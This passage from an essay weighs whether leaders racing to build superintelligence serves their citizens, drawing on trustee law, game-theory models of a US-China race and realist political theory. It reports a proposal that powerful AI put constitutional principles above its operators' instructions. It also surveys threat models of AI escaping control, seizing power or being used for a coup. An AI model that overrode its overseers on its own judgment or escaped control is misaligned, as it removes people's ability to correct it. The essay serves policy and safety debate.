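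The comparison with a trustee therefore cannot prove what leaders owe, but it is still useful in answering people who appeal to loyalty. They can hardly object to considering how we judge trustees, since we demand the most loyalty from them.

### Why a prudent trustee does not stake the whole fund

Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, a trustee must choose an overall balance of risk and return that suits the trust's purposes and the circumstances of the people it supports. She must normally spread the money over many investments. Courts judge her decisions by what she could have known at the time, not by how they turned out.

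Suppose someone offers her a bet with a 90% chance of tripling whatever she stakes and a 10% chance of losing it all. Each dollar staked returns $2.70 on average, so a trustee who cared only about the average return would stake the entire fund every time the offer came up. After seven rounds, the average fund would have grown more than a thousandfold. But the chance that the family still had any money would be only about 48% (0.9⁷), and the average comes entirely from those cases.

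No court would accept the average outcome as a defence. The family cannot live on money they might have had, and once the fund is gone, the trustee has nothing left to win it back with. A leader who races could face a similar series of bets if each new generation of AI brings its own chance of losing control. The percentages here are only illustrative, since those for AI are unknown, but the reason for refusing to bet everything does not depend on them.

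The same law does not excuse a trustee who avoids all risk. A trustee who left the money in a savings account for thirty years while inflation reduced its value would also fail the family. By analogy, a leader who kept AI out of hospitals and factories because something might go wrong would be a poor steward of the country.

Unlike a trustee, a state cannot diversify. A trustee can own a little of five hundred companies, but a country has one population, and an AI system that escaped human control could threaten all of it at once. This difference supports caution, because a trustee can buy risky shares only by spreading the money, and someone who cannot spread a risk has to take less of it. Countries can, however, spread their technological efforts. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguish a general technological lead over China, which had long been the aim of American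 policy, from a race to build superintelligence, and argue that the United States could pursue the lead without joining the race.

A harder objection is that declining to race also puts citizens at risk. If China built a superintelligence that it could control while the United States held back, Americans might lose their independence for good. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that a government concerned only with national survival might rationally build superintelligence, despite the danger to all humanity, if it believed that holding back would put the nation in greater danger from its rival.

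Trustees can face choices like this too. Suppose the trust's only asset is a family firm. A competitor is about to launch a product that could bankrupt the firm, and the firm can match it only by taking out a loan so large that it could also bankrupt the firm. The trustee may be right to borrow. But she has to compare the two dangers on the evidence and find out whether there is a safer option, such as a merger with the competitor. If she borrowed without asking the competitor about a merger, she would have neglected her duty of care, even if the gamble made the family rich.

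The objection shows that a loyal and careful leader might race, but not that loyalty requires the greatest possible advantage. Its reason for racing is to avoid ruin, and a lead just large enough to stop China from coercing Americans would do that. A larger lead needs another justification, especially if it adds to the risk of losing control. Comparing the danger of coercion with the danger of losing control requires evidence that no account of loyalty can provide.

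The duty of care does guide how a leader should look for the answer. Vance's doubt that America could pause while China might not was a reason to find out what China would accept and how each country could check on the other. A president who calls the warnings a hoax may have met the duty, but only if he reached that view by examining the evidence with people who disagreed with him.

### Whether a lead makes citizens better off

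A lead is a comparison between countries, so people can become better or worse off while it stays the same. If the United States and China both slowed down by a year, the American lead could stay the same, but Americans would get another year of safety research and wait a year longer for new medicines. If both countries sped up, the lead might not change, but everyone would be in more danger. Export controls can also widen the lead without curing any Americans or giving them jobs.

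Locke thought people entrust power to a government for their own preservation. On that view, a president should value a lead in AI only as far as it keeps Americans alive and free. Endicott considers this too narrow, because communities can do many other things worth doing, such as running a health service, going to the Moon or building bridges over the Firth of Forth. He seems right, and a supporter of racing could add faster medical research and economic growth to his list.

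But citizens get most of those benefits from using AI well, and much less from their country building it first. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain its advantage from human-level AI by spreading it through the economy rather than by leading its development. Being first can bring large profits, some of which reach ordinary people through wages, taxes and pensions. A leader who races for prosperity should be able to estimate how much of those profits ordinary people would receive.

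Impartiality complicates this because citizens have different interests. A 75-year-old woman with an incurable illness might reasonably accept a considerable risk of catastrophe for a chance that AI finds a treatment in time. Her granddaughter, who has seventy years to lose and could wait ten years for the same treatment, might not. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, so neither will see most of the decades they are putting at stake or protecting. A careful trustee in their position would check her own judgment, though their ages are no evidence that they care only about the near future.

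People not yet born have no vote. Courts sometimes appoint someone to represent unborn beneficiaries in a dispute over a trust's terms, but nobody at a summit represents future people. It is hard to say what leaders owe them, partly because a catastrophe could prevent them from ever existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. A leader can see the force of impartiality without settling that question, since tens of millions of today's citizens are children. But impartiality does not always favour delay. If China really would use a lead to dominate America for generations, children would suffer most from that too.

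### When a leader gains power over the citizens

Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner overpower other countries' armed forces. Katzke and Futerman point out that the same system would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage at home. That might be one company, the director of a government project or part of the national security establishment. They argue that a successful coup would become far more likely and that liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

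They present this as a danger to democracy, and it is also a conflict of interest that would disqualify a trustee. A leader who races on the citizens' behalf might end up with more power over them than any ruler has had. He could want that power for its own sake while sincerely believing that he is protecting them. Like the trustee who wants to buy the house, he has a conflict of interest even if he is honest.

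A leader's conflict of interest over AI could take away the means of correcting a bad decision, which conflicts of interest in other fields usually leave in place. This makes it different from the ordinary way leaders gain from doing their jobs well. A president who wins a war becomes more popular and more powerful, and it would be absurd to forbid him to defend the country for that reason, but citizens can still change their minds and vote for someone else. Locke argued that the people can judge and remove a ruler who breaks their trust, and even dictators have so far needed soldiers, police officers and clerks who might refuse to obey. A leader with AI systems that could do those jobs would need far fewer willing people.

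The risk that AI could make someone an absolute ruler depends on the same forecasts as the case for racing. If AI never becomes powerful enough to overwhelm a modern army, nobody will be able to use it to take absolute power by force, but it also won't give either country a decisive military advantage over the other. People who want to race for decisive power over China therefore cannot consistently dismiss the danger at home. Even weaker systems could help a government read its citizens' messages or identify everyone at a protest.

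The conflict is worse in China, where citizens already cannot vote Xi out. Katzke and Futerman agree with supporters of racing that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by an authoritarian China. But they argue that America might lose the democratic character that makes its leadership preferable, because a race would push the government to build superintelligence quickly, secretly and without consulting the public.

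In private law a trustee with a conflict of interest can give up the personal interest, hand the decision to someone else, or disclose everything and obtain consent. No leader can ask every citizen for consent, so the duty would demand the nearest public equivalents:

- **Approval by the legislature.** Congress, rather than the president alone, would decide whether the government should build or take over systems with decisive military power.
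- **Divided control.** No single official, company or agency could direct the most powerful systems, and courts and inspectors from outside the executive could find out how officials were using them.
- **Systems that refuse unlawful orders.** Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.
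- **No private stake.** Officials who decide the pace of AI would give up their investments in companies that profit from it. Even Davis, who rejects the broader theory, finds narrow rules against self-dealing mostly unobjectionable.

Secrecy is the main practical obstacle. If the government disclosed how its best systems worked, China could copy them. Courts have also let the government keep secrets that a private trustee could not. In *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation*, a case that Davis discusses, the Supreme Court let the government withhold legal advice about money it held in trust for a Native American tribe. Congress could address some of the secrecy problem by having a small committee examine AI programmes in private, as it does with intelligence agencies. The public can also know who may give orders to a system, and who can stop them, without learning how to build it.

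All of these safeguards take time to set up, and the technical one may not exist yet. A leader who pushed ahead before the safeguards were in place would be asking citizens to trust him with a power they had no protection against. This reason for restraint would remain even if engineers solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Whose judgment should prevail

Leaders could let citizens decide how much risk to run for an AI lead, or they could use their own judgment. Political theorists call a representative who carries out the voters' wishes a delegate, and one who relies on his own judgment a trustee. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he would not promise to follow their instructions. "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment," he said, adding that he would betray them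 if he sacrificed it to their opinion.

The law recognizes both agents, who must obey the person who appointed them, and trustees, who follow the terms of the trust and can usually refuse the beneficiaries' demands. Whether a president must do what voters want therefore depends partly on which of these he resembles, and scholars who call him a fiduciary disagree about that. In *Fiduciary Administration*, a work on how American government agencies make rules, Criddle (2010) emphasizes acting deliberately and reasonably for the public welfare instead of obeying a public will that may soon change.

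Burke's reason, that the people who hear the arguments should make the decision, applies with some force to AI. A president can see classified reports on Chinese laboratories and question engineers about what their models did in testing, while most voters know only what politicians and companies choose to tell them. If he learned that the next generation of systems was probably uncontrollable, it would be perverse to build it because a poll favoured winning the race. He could also have secret evidence that a pause that voters supported would be disastrous.

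But Burke's argument assumes that the representative's judgment is disinterested and that voters can correct his mistakes. Burke angered Bristol's voters by supporting freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there when he saw that he would lose. Voters could not remove a president after a catastrophe that killed them, and they might be unable to remove one who controlled a superintelligence. A president therefore has the weakest claim to rely on his own judgment when his decision could leave voters unable to remove him.

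A leader should not knowingly lead citizens into a disaster just because they asked for it. Nor should a leader pursue decisive power in their name unless the legislature has agreed on their behalf after an honest account of the risks. Restraint also needs citizens' support, especially if it costs them money, although they can reverse most forms of it at the next election. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative who goes against people's wishes owes them an explanation in terms of their interests. "Whoever wins with AI, wins" does not meet that standard because it leaves out what citizens would win and what they might lose.

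## When does racing serve the citizens it is meant to protect?

Even a president who owed nothing to anyone abroad would need to know whether racing was good for Americans, because a worldwide catastrophe would kill them too. Supporters of racing think that losing to China would be a disaster for Americans, and opponents think the same about losing control of AI. Both could be right, so a president has to compare how bad the two disasters would be and ask how much his decision changes the chance of each.

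### A small model of the choice

Suppose the race can end in one of three ways:

- The leader's own country wins and keeps control of its AI. This scores 1.
- The rival wins and keeps control of its AI. This scores 1 − W, where W is what citizens lose by coming second. If W is 1, they lose everything that made winning worth having. If W is 0.4, they lose less than half of it, perhaps because the rival trades with them and mostly leaves them alone.
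- Nobody keeps control, and a catastrophe follows. This scores −C.

If r is the chance of catastrophe under a policy, and p is the country's chance of winning provided there is no catastrophe, the policy's average score is:

(1 − r)(1 − W(1 − p)) − rC

An average was a bad guide for the trustee with the tempting bet because it treated ruin as no worse than having zero dollars. Here, citizens can make C large enough to reflect how bad they think ruin would be.

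The inputs in this table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Policy | p | Chance of catastrophe (r) | Chance that China wins | Chance that America wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race while China races | 0.6 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Hold back alone while China races | 0.3 | 10% | 63% | 27% |
| Keep a verified pact with China | 0.5 | 2% | 49% | 49% |

Holding back alone is still dangerous, because China could lose control of its own AI.

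If W is 1, racing scores 0.51 − 0.15C and holding back alone scores 0.27 − 0.10C, so racing is better only if C is below 4.8. If W is 0.4, racing is better only if C is below 1.32. Both thresholds reflect the same trade-off. Compared with holding back alone, racing lowers the chance that China wins by 29 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5. With these inputs, racing is better if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 5.8 times the loss from China winning, with both losses measured relative to a safe win.

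A citizen can find her own ratio by imagining a choice between guaranteed Chinese supremacy and a gamble that ends in either American victory or catastrophe. If she would take the gamble at a chance of catastrophe above about 17% (1 in 5.8), she should prefer racing to holding back alone. Most parents would probably refuse even if the chance of catastrophe were much lower, though people who have lived under a totalitarian government might not.

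The pact does much better. If W is 1, the pact beats racing once C exceeds about 0.15, and if W is 0.4, it does so even when C is zero. Compared with the pact, racing makes a Chinese victory 15 percentage points less likely but catastrophe 13 points more likely, so catastrophe has to be only slightly worse than losing for the pact to be better.

The pact requires China to agree and then comply. If China cheated in secret, only America would be holding back. Suppose China will race if America refuses to sign. If W and C are both 1, signing is better than racing only if the president is at least 63% sure that China will comply. If C is 3 instead, he needs to be only 20% sure.

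These results depend heavily on how much one country can achieve alone. If American restraint lowered the risk only from 15% to 14%, because China would probably cause the catastrophe anyway, catastrophe would have to be about 26 times as bad as losing for unilateral restraint to make sense. Vance's doubt about pausing while China carried on is therefore serious, even for someone worried about the danger of AI.

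### What living citizens would pay to avoid a catastrophe

A president can justify preventing human extinction by counting only his own living citizens, without relying, as some arguments do, on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments already use for road safety and pollution would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now.

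American agencies put a price on safety by estimating what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Suppose a safety rule lowered every American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth about $3.4 trillion at the same price. So a rule that cost the "trillions of dollars" Trump worries about might still be worth the money.

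The method becomes unreliable when the risks are large. People cannot pay more than they have, so multiplying again to value a five-point reduction at $170 trillion would be a mistake. A fair analysis would also have to count what Americans would lose if the rule let China win. But Shulman and Thornley's argument still gives people with ordinary moral views, and no unusual concern for foreigners, a reason to want expensive precautions.

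### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats his words as the essence of the view it opposes. Nuclear weapons might not protect the loser, because a superintelligence might find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely. If so, W is close to 1, and losing might be nearly as bad for citizens as a catastrophe.

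He also argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a "healthy lead" to get safety right. A country two years ahead of its rival can stop for six months to test a worrying system, but it may feel that it can't if its lead is only two months. Washington could then use its lead to set up an international safety regime.

This is a better argument than "whoever wins, wins". Suppose, in the model, that a racing America could lower its risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10% by spending its lead on safety. Racing would then be better than holding back alone, however bad a catastrophe would be, because the risk of catastrophe would be the same and the chance of losing would be lower. The pact would still be better than racing if catastrophe was more than about 1.6 times as bad as losing.

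Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two reasons for speed before arguing against it. If advanced AI can cure diseases, people will die waiting for it. Research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, may also need powerful AI, both to study and to help with the work. In that case, slowing AI would also slow alignment research, and a pause would achieve less than it seems to.

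Aschenbrenner's plan is weakest when the leader has to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that he assumed an American government would make safety a priority, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. He also assumed that China would not go to war to stop the United States from getting superintelligence, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. A lead protects citizens only if their president is willing to slow down and lose some of it, which may be hard for a president who gained the lead by promising never to fall behind.

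Others share Aschenbrenner's fears but reject his conclusion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make great-power war more likely. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who doubts that people could control a superintelligence.) They thought officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, much as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. But they compared several countries taking that risk to "global Russian roulette".

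They proposed deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert operations or cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try. Under this plan, America would not have to win the race as long as it could stop anyone else from winning.

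Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence could last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let countries build powerful AI without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. AI companies may also become so good at resisting cyberattacks that only missiles would stop them, and a government might hit the wrong building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule deterrence out, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

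### How much would the winner really get?

The case for racing depends on what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one country dominate all the others. They argue that being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work, might not provide that lead. If successive generations of AI were numbered, a country with generation 30 could probably overwhelm one with generation 15, but might not be able to overwhelm one with generation 29. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and factories and robots may improve more slowly than software.

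Keeping a large lead would also be difficult. One security framework ranks defences from 1 to 5, where 5 means a company could keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Chinese spies who stole a finished model could wipe out much of a lead that had cost America hundreds of billions of dollars. If American security were good enough to stop them, China would have more reason to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman present this as a dilemma for anyone who wants the United States to race.

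A supporter of racing can reply that self-improving AI might pull so far ahead, so quickly, that neither theft nor sabotage would matter. This is possible, and it's probably the best reason to think that W is close to 1, but it is also a reason to think that r is high. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would leave researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Losing control would also do the most harm if the system could defeat every army on Earth.

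So people who enter a high W in the model should usually raise r as well. Suppose such rapid progress meant a 25% risk of catastrophe if America raced and 15% if it held back alone. Racing would then make sense only if catastrophe was less than about three times as bad as losing, instead of 5.8 times. Those figures are as speculative as the original ones. If AI progresses slowly, America has less to gain by winning and less to fear from coming second.

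### How racing could make citizens less safe

Many people think of AI catastrophe as a single event in which a machine turns on its makers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned AI takes power from humans.
- A small group uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country goes to war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
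- A series of AI-driven shocks weakens society until it collapses.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI, each for sensible reasons, until they no longer run their own affairs.

Solving alignment would directly remove only the first danger. Small risks also add up. If five such risks were independent and each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%.

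Preventing most of these dangers requires laws, treaties and new habits as well as engineering, and those take time. Racing also makes much safety research less useful. A company can test whether its new model will deceive people or help with an attack, but the results are of little use if competition keeps it from stopping. If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

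Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead to war or loss of control, and that the United States might lose it, a danger most supporters of racing leave out. They expect a race to leave less time for decisions in a crisis and to tempt governments to let machines control nuclear weapons. Because AI strength is harder to measure than the number of planes and missiles, two governments could each go to war believing it was the stronger. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China could already end up fighting over.

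They are more cautious about deliberate attacks on AI projects. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to start a nuclear war over it, and it's hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres while those centres appeared to be doing ordinary business. That might change if one side saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could instead make relations between the great powers more stable.

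### When a pause would be in both countries' interest

Critics of a pause often say it cannot last, because each country would do better by breaking it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to test this claim in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that had not gone through peer review.

In their model, two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Besides the winner's advantage W and the cost of catastrophe C, as defined above, the model has two variables: the capability gap, which is how far one country is ahead, and technological uncertainty σ, which determines how reliably that country will win. When σ is close to zero, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. As σ grows, the outcome becomes more like a coin toss.

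In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses and wins has none. They chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of the chance of human extinction were around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters as bad as extinction. The choice is reasonable, but the researchers were estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, and Roussel and colleagues attribute the whole 15% to racing.

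Suppose the countries are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. According to the paper's formulas, a country that raced while its rival paused would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A country that paused while its rival raced would have only an 18% chance of winning, and would still face a 12% risk of catastrophe, since its reckless rival would probably win. Each country would therefore keep to a shared pause if C was at least 1.59, but would pause alone only if C was at least 8.86.

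Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to distinguish four "worlds":

- In Preemption, both countries race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. With the numbers above, this happens when C is below 1.59.
- In Trust, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise will race. This happens when C is between 1.59 and 8.86.
- In Safe Harmony, both countries fear catastrophe so much that each would pause whatever the other did.
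- In Subversion, the leading country pauses and the one behind races to catch up. It takes a large gap to produce this. If the leader had about a 95% chance of winning on equal terms, it would pause regardless of C, but its rival would race unless C was above 3.93.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a shared pause drops to 0.81 and the threshold for pausing alone drops to 5.91. Greater uncertainty about who will win lowers the threshold for pausing alone even more. If σ rises to 0.2 while W stays at 1, the thresholds drop to 0.76 for a shared pause and 2.16 for pausing alone, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage.

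A moderate lead gives the country ahead more reason to keep to a shared pause than the country behind. If the country ahead would win 73% of the time on equal terms, it should keep to the pause once C reaches 0.39, but the country behind should do so only once C reaches 2.79. Trump believes that America is ahead. If he is right, he has more reason than Xi to accept a mutual pause, and the hard part would be offering Xi enough to make it worthwhile for him.

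The authors admit that they have simplified a great deal. In their model, each country chooses once, although real governments can change course as they learn more. Each can only race or pause, not continue with better safety measures. There are only two countries, and the authors expect that more competitors would make pausing harder. Both countries know who is ahead, and the harm from a catastrophe is known and the same for both. Each country behaves like a single person, whereas an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interests. The race ends when one country builds superintelligence, though in reality the other might go on to build its own and lose control of it.

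Another simplification favours the paper's conclusion. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still ends up with a superintelligence that is certain to be safe. A real pause would only give researchers more time for work that might fail. The paper also describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but its equations always produce a winner, so they cannot represent a race towards something nobody can build.

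Their claim that the world is moving towards a pause is less convincing than the mathematics. They think governments' perception of C is rising, and they cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the international summits that began in Britain. But Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI summarises the work in *The Selfish Moratorium*, which concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the great powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the dangers.

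The paper establishes only that a pause need not be against a country's interests. A leader who says a pause always would be is making an assumption about C.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who consider the race inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off holding back. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to. The difference matters a lot to a president because reassurance might be enough to change a rival's mind in a trust dilemma, while in a prisoner's dilemma inspectors could do little unless there were also penalties for cheating.

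Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how a prisoner's dilemma can become a trust dilemma. In their prisoner's dilemma, a country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They get a trust dilemma by lowering the score for mutual racing to 1 because a race is so dangerous, lowering the score for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and raising the score for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation brings benefits of its own. They ask readers to trust only the order of these numbers, but a supporter of racing would dispute that order. Someone who is confident that the winner would dominate the world will still rank racing alone above mutual restraint.

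Even in the final version of the game, a country whose rival is determined to race scores 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. The paper takes no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, partly because extinction could be much worse than foreign domination. It argues that no government can be certain that its rival will race, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to do so.

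Katzke and Futerman use different numbers, giving each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. On those scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect. The threshold is so low because they judged mutual restraint to be ten times as good as a race, a ratio they did not measure.

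They also concede that racing can be rational, and illustrate this with numbers. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that regards all these outcomes as equally bad will build. But although conquest and extinction might both end the United States, conquest would leave people alive. If the 20% consisted entirely of Chinese domination, Americans should want their government to build only if they thought extinction was less than twice as bad as domination. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, was willing to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" rather than risk ending humanity.

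RAND, an American research institute, has published a gloomier analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). It starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but in the stable outcome each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because game theorists often find that players cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

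This conflicts less with the other work than it seems to. Root begins with growth and military rivalry, and finds room for cooperation after adding dangers that threaten both players. The other papers assume from the start that a race could destroy the winner. Those other papers are also not independent sources, since Leonard Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here, and the Roussel paper has two authors affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A president who wants to know which game he is playing has to decide how dangerous AI is, and he can't learn that from the games themselves.

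If it is a trust dilemma, he would also need to know whether he could check on China. Arms control often fails because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating can also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would rule out a treaty on AI in general, which has many civilian and military uses. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would currently need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and that governments could keep these apart from the computers their armed forces use. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide more evidence. Checking would become harder if better algorithms let people train such systems with much less computing power.

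A president who cannot get a pact still has options besides racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. It would make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience could help citizens by limiting the damage from an AI disaster and making it less terrible to come second. Even a convinced supporter of racing should want it, since it does not depend on trusting China.

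### Is China racing?

Whether China is racing affects which row of the table a president is in. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear, at least from what China says and does in public, that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American companies, officials and commentators had created the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. Some of them may sincerely believe it, but technology companies also have a commercial interest in promoting it, much as weapons makers have had in exaggerating foreign threats.

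There is also evidence on the other side, since Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan rather than a national programme, but America's frontier AI also comes from private companies. A secret government project might also leave few public traces. Katzke and Futerman's point about satellites is somewhat reassuring, because satellites would probably detect its data centres.

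In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the US government's behaviour was inconsistent with an all-out race, since it had repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. That evidence is weaker now because the Commerce Department tightened the rules in November. Chinese officials could reasonably see the tighter rules, together with Trump's talk of winning, as a sign that the United States is racing.

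If so, America could help create the rival it fears. The first two rows of the table assume that China will race whatever the United States does, and a president who treats that as settled will never learn whether the third row was possible. He could test the assumption with little to lose by sharing American methods for keeping AI under control, as the United States once gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans would be safer if China used those methods, even if the two countries never agreed to slow down.

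## What have political realists held that a statesman owes?

Weighing one danger against another makes sense only if a leader has a choice and others may judge it. Some political realists deny both. Joseph Nye (2019) sets out their reasoning in *What Is a Moral Foreign Policy?* They argue that no world government protects states from one another, so each must provide for its own defence, and that when survival is at stake the ends justify the means. On this view, a leader with no real alternative cannot have done wrong. *Why morals matter in foreign policy*, published in The Strategist, adds that by the same reasoning, asking whether a foreign policy was moral is a category mistake, like asking whether one broom dances better than another.

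People often call this view political realism, the tradition that judges statesmen by prudence, power and national survival rather than private morality. Realism still includes duties, since "each state must provide for its own defence" is a claim about duty. A president who handed the country to China because he was tired of the job would have had a choice, and realists would condemn him for it. The leading realists of the twentieth century had definite views about what a leader owes, but they did not write about a race to superintelligence, so applying their views to one requires inference.

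### Weber on answering for results

In January 1919, two months after Germany's defeat in the First World War, the sociologist Max Weber described two ways of acting morally in a lecture to students in Munich, published as *Politics as Vocation*. A person with an "ethic of ultimate ends", or conviction, does what is right and leaves the results to God. If the results are bad, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. A person with an "ethic of responsibility" answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, including those caused by other people's ordinary failings. Weber thought such a person has no right to assume that people are good.

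Both sides of the AI debate include people with an ethic of conviction. One is the campaigner who wants America to stop building frontier AI because he believes building it is wrong, and does not ask what China would do next. Another is the president who races because he believes America ought to lead, and would blame any disaster on China's refusal to slow down. Weber would also hold this president responsible for China's racing if the president could foresee that his own racing would cause it.

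Weber's point about ordinary failings also counts against optimistic plans, whether for racing or for a pact with China. Aschenbrenner's plan needs companies to report problems honestly and a president to give up part of a lead he promised to keep. A pact needs officials in both countries not to cheat. Weber would expect some of these people to fail, and would want to know what happens then.

He also noticed that people who preach love against violence will suddenly call for one last violent act meant to end all violence. German officers, he said, had told their men before every offensive that this one would bring victory and peace. The hope of winning a decisive lead in AI and then using it to make the world safe has the same form. Some offensives do end wars, so the hope may not be foolish, but a leader who relies on it should have a plan in case the race continues.

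Weber's ethic of responsibility does not specify how much danger is too much. He wrote that no ethics can determine when a good end justifies dangerous means, even when the evil results are only possible. In a note to *Statesmanship and Moral Choice* (1949), the political scientist Arnold Wolfers read him as implicitly telling leaders to choose the course with the least evil consequences. That leaves open whose harm counts. In *The Political Ethics of International Relations* (1988), Stanley Hoffmann objected that Weber expected a German statesman to pursue German interests alone, and presented this as an absolute duty although nothing in his philosophy made one nation's goals better than another's. Hoffmann was right that this duty is a separate assumption, because a leader could answer for all the foreseeable results of racing, including deaths in other countries such as Kenya, and still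 be following an ethic of responsibility.

At the end of the lecture, Weber says that the two ethics complement each other. He admires the mature person who feels responsible for consequences and yet at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." A president could therefore conclude that racing had the best expected results, refuse to risk humanity on it, and still be the kind of politician Weber respected.

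### Niebuhr on the selfishness of groups

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr tried to explain why decent people form selfish nations. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), he argued that individuals can imagine what others need and sometimes put it before their own interests, but that groups are much worse at this. Patriotism adds to the problem because a citizen who makes sacrifices for her country is being unselfish, so she may not notice that the country is using her sacrifices for selfish ends. An engineer who works eighty hours a week to keep the free world ahead in AI could be in this position.

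Niebuhr concluded that appeals to reason and conscience alone would not restrain a powerful group, and that other groups needed power to resist it. An American president who agreed would not give up the means of resisting China in the hope that China would be grateful. He would also distrust his own government's stated reasons for wanting to be first, since Niebuhr's account applies to every nation.

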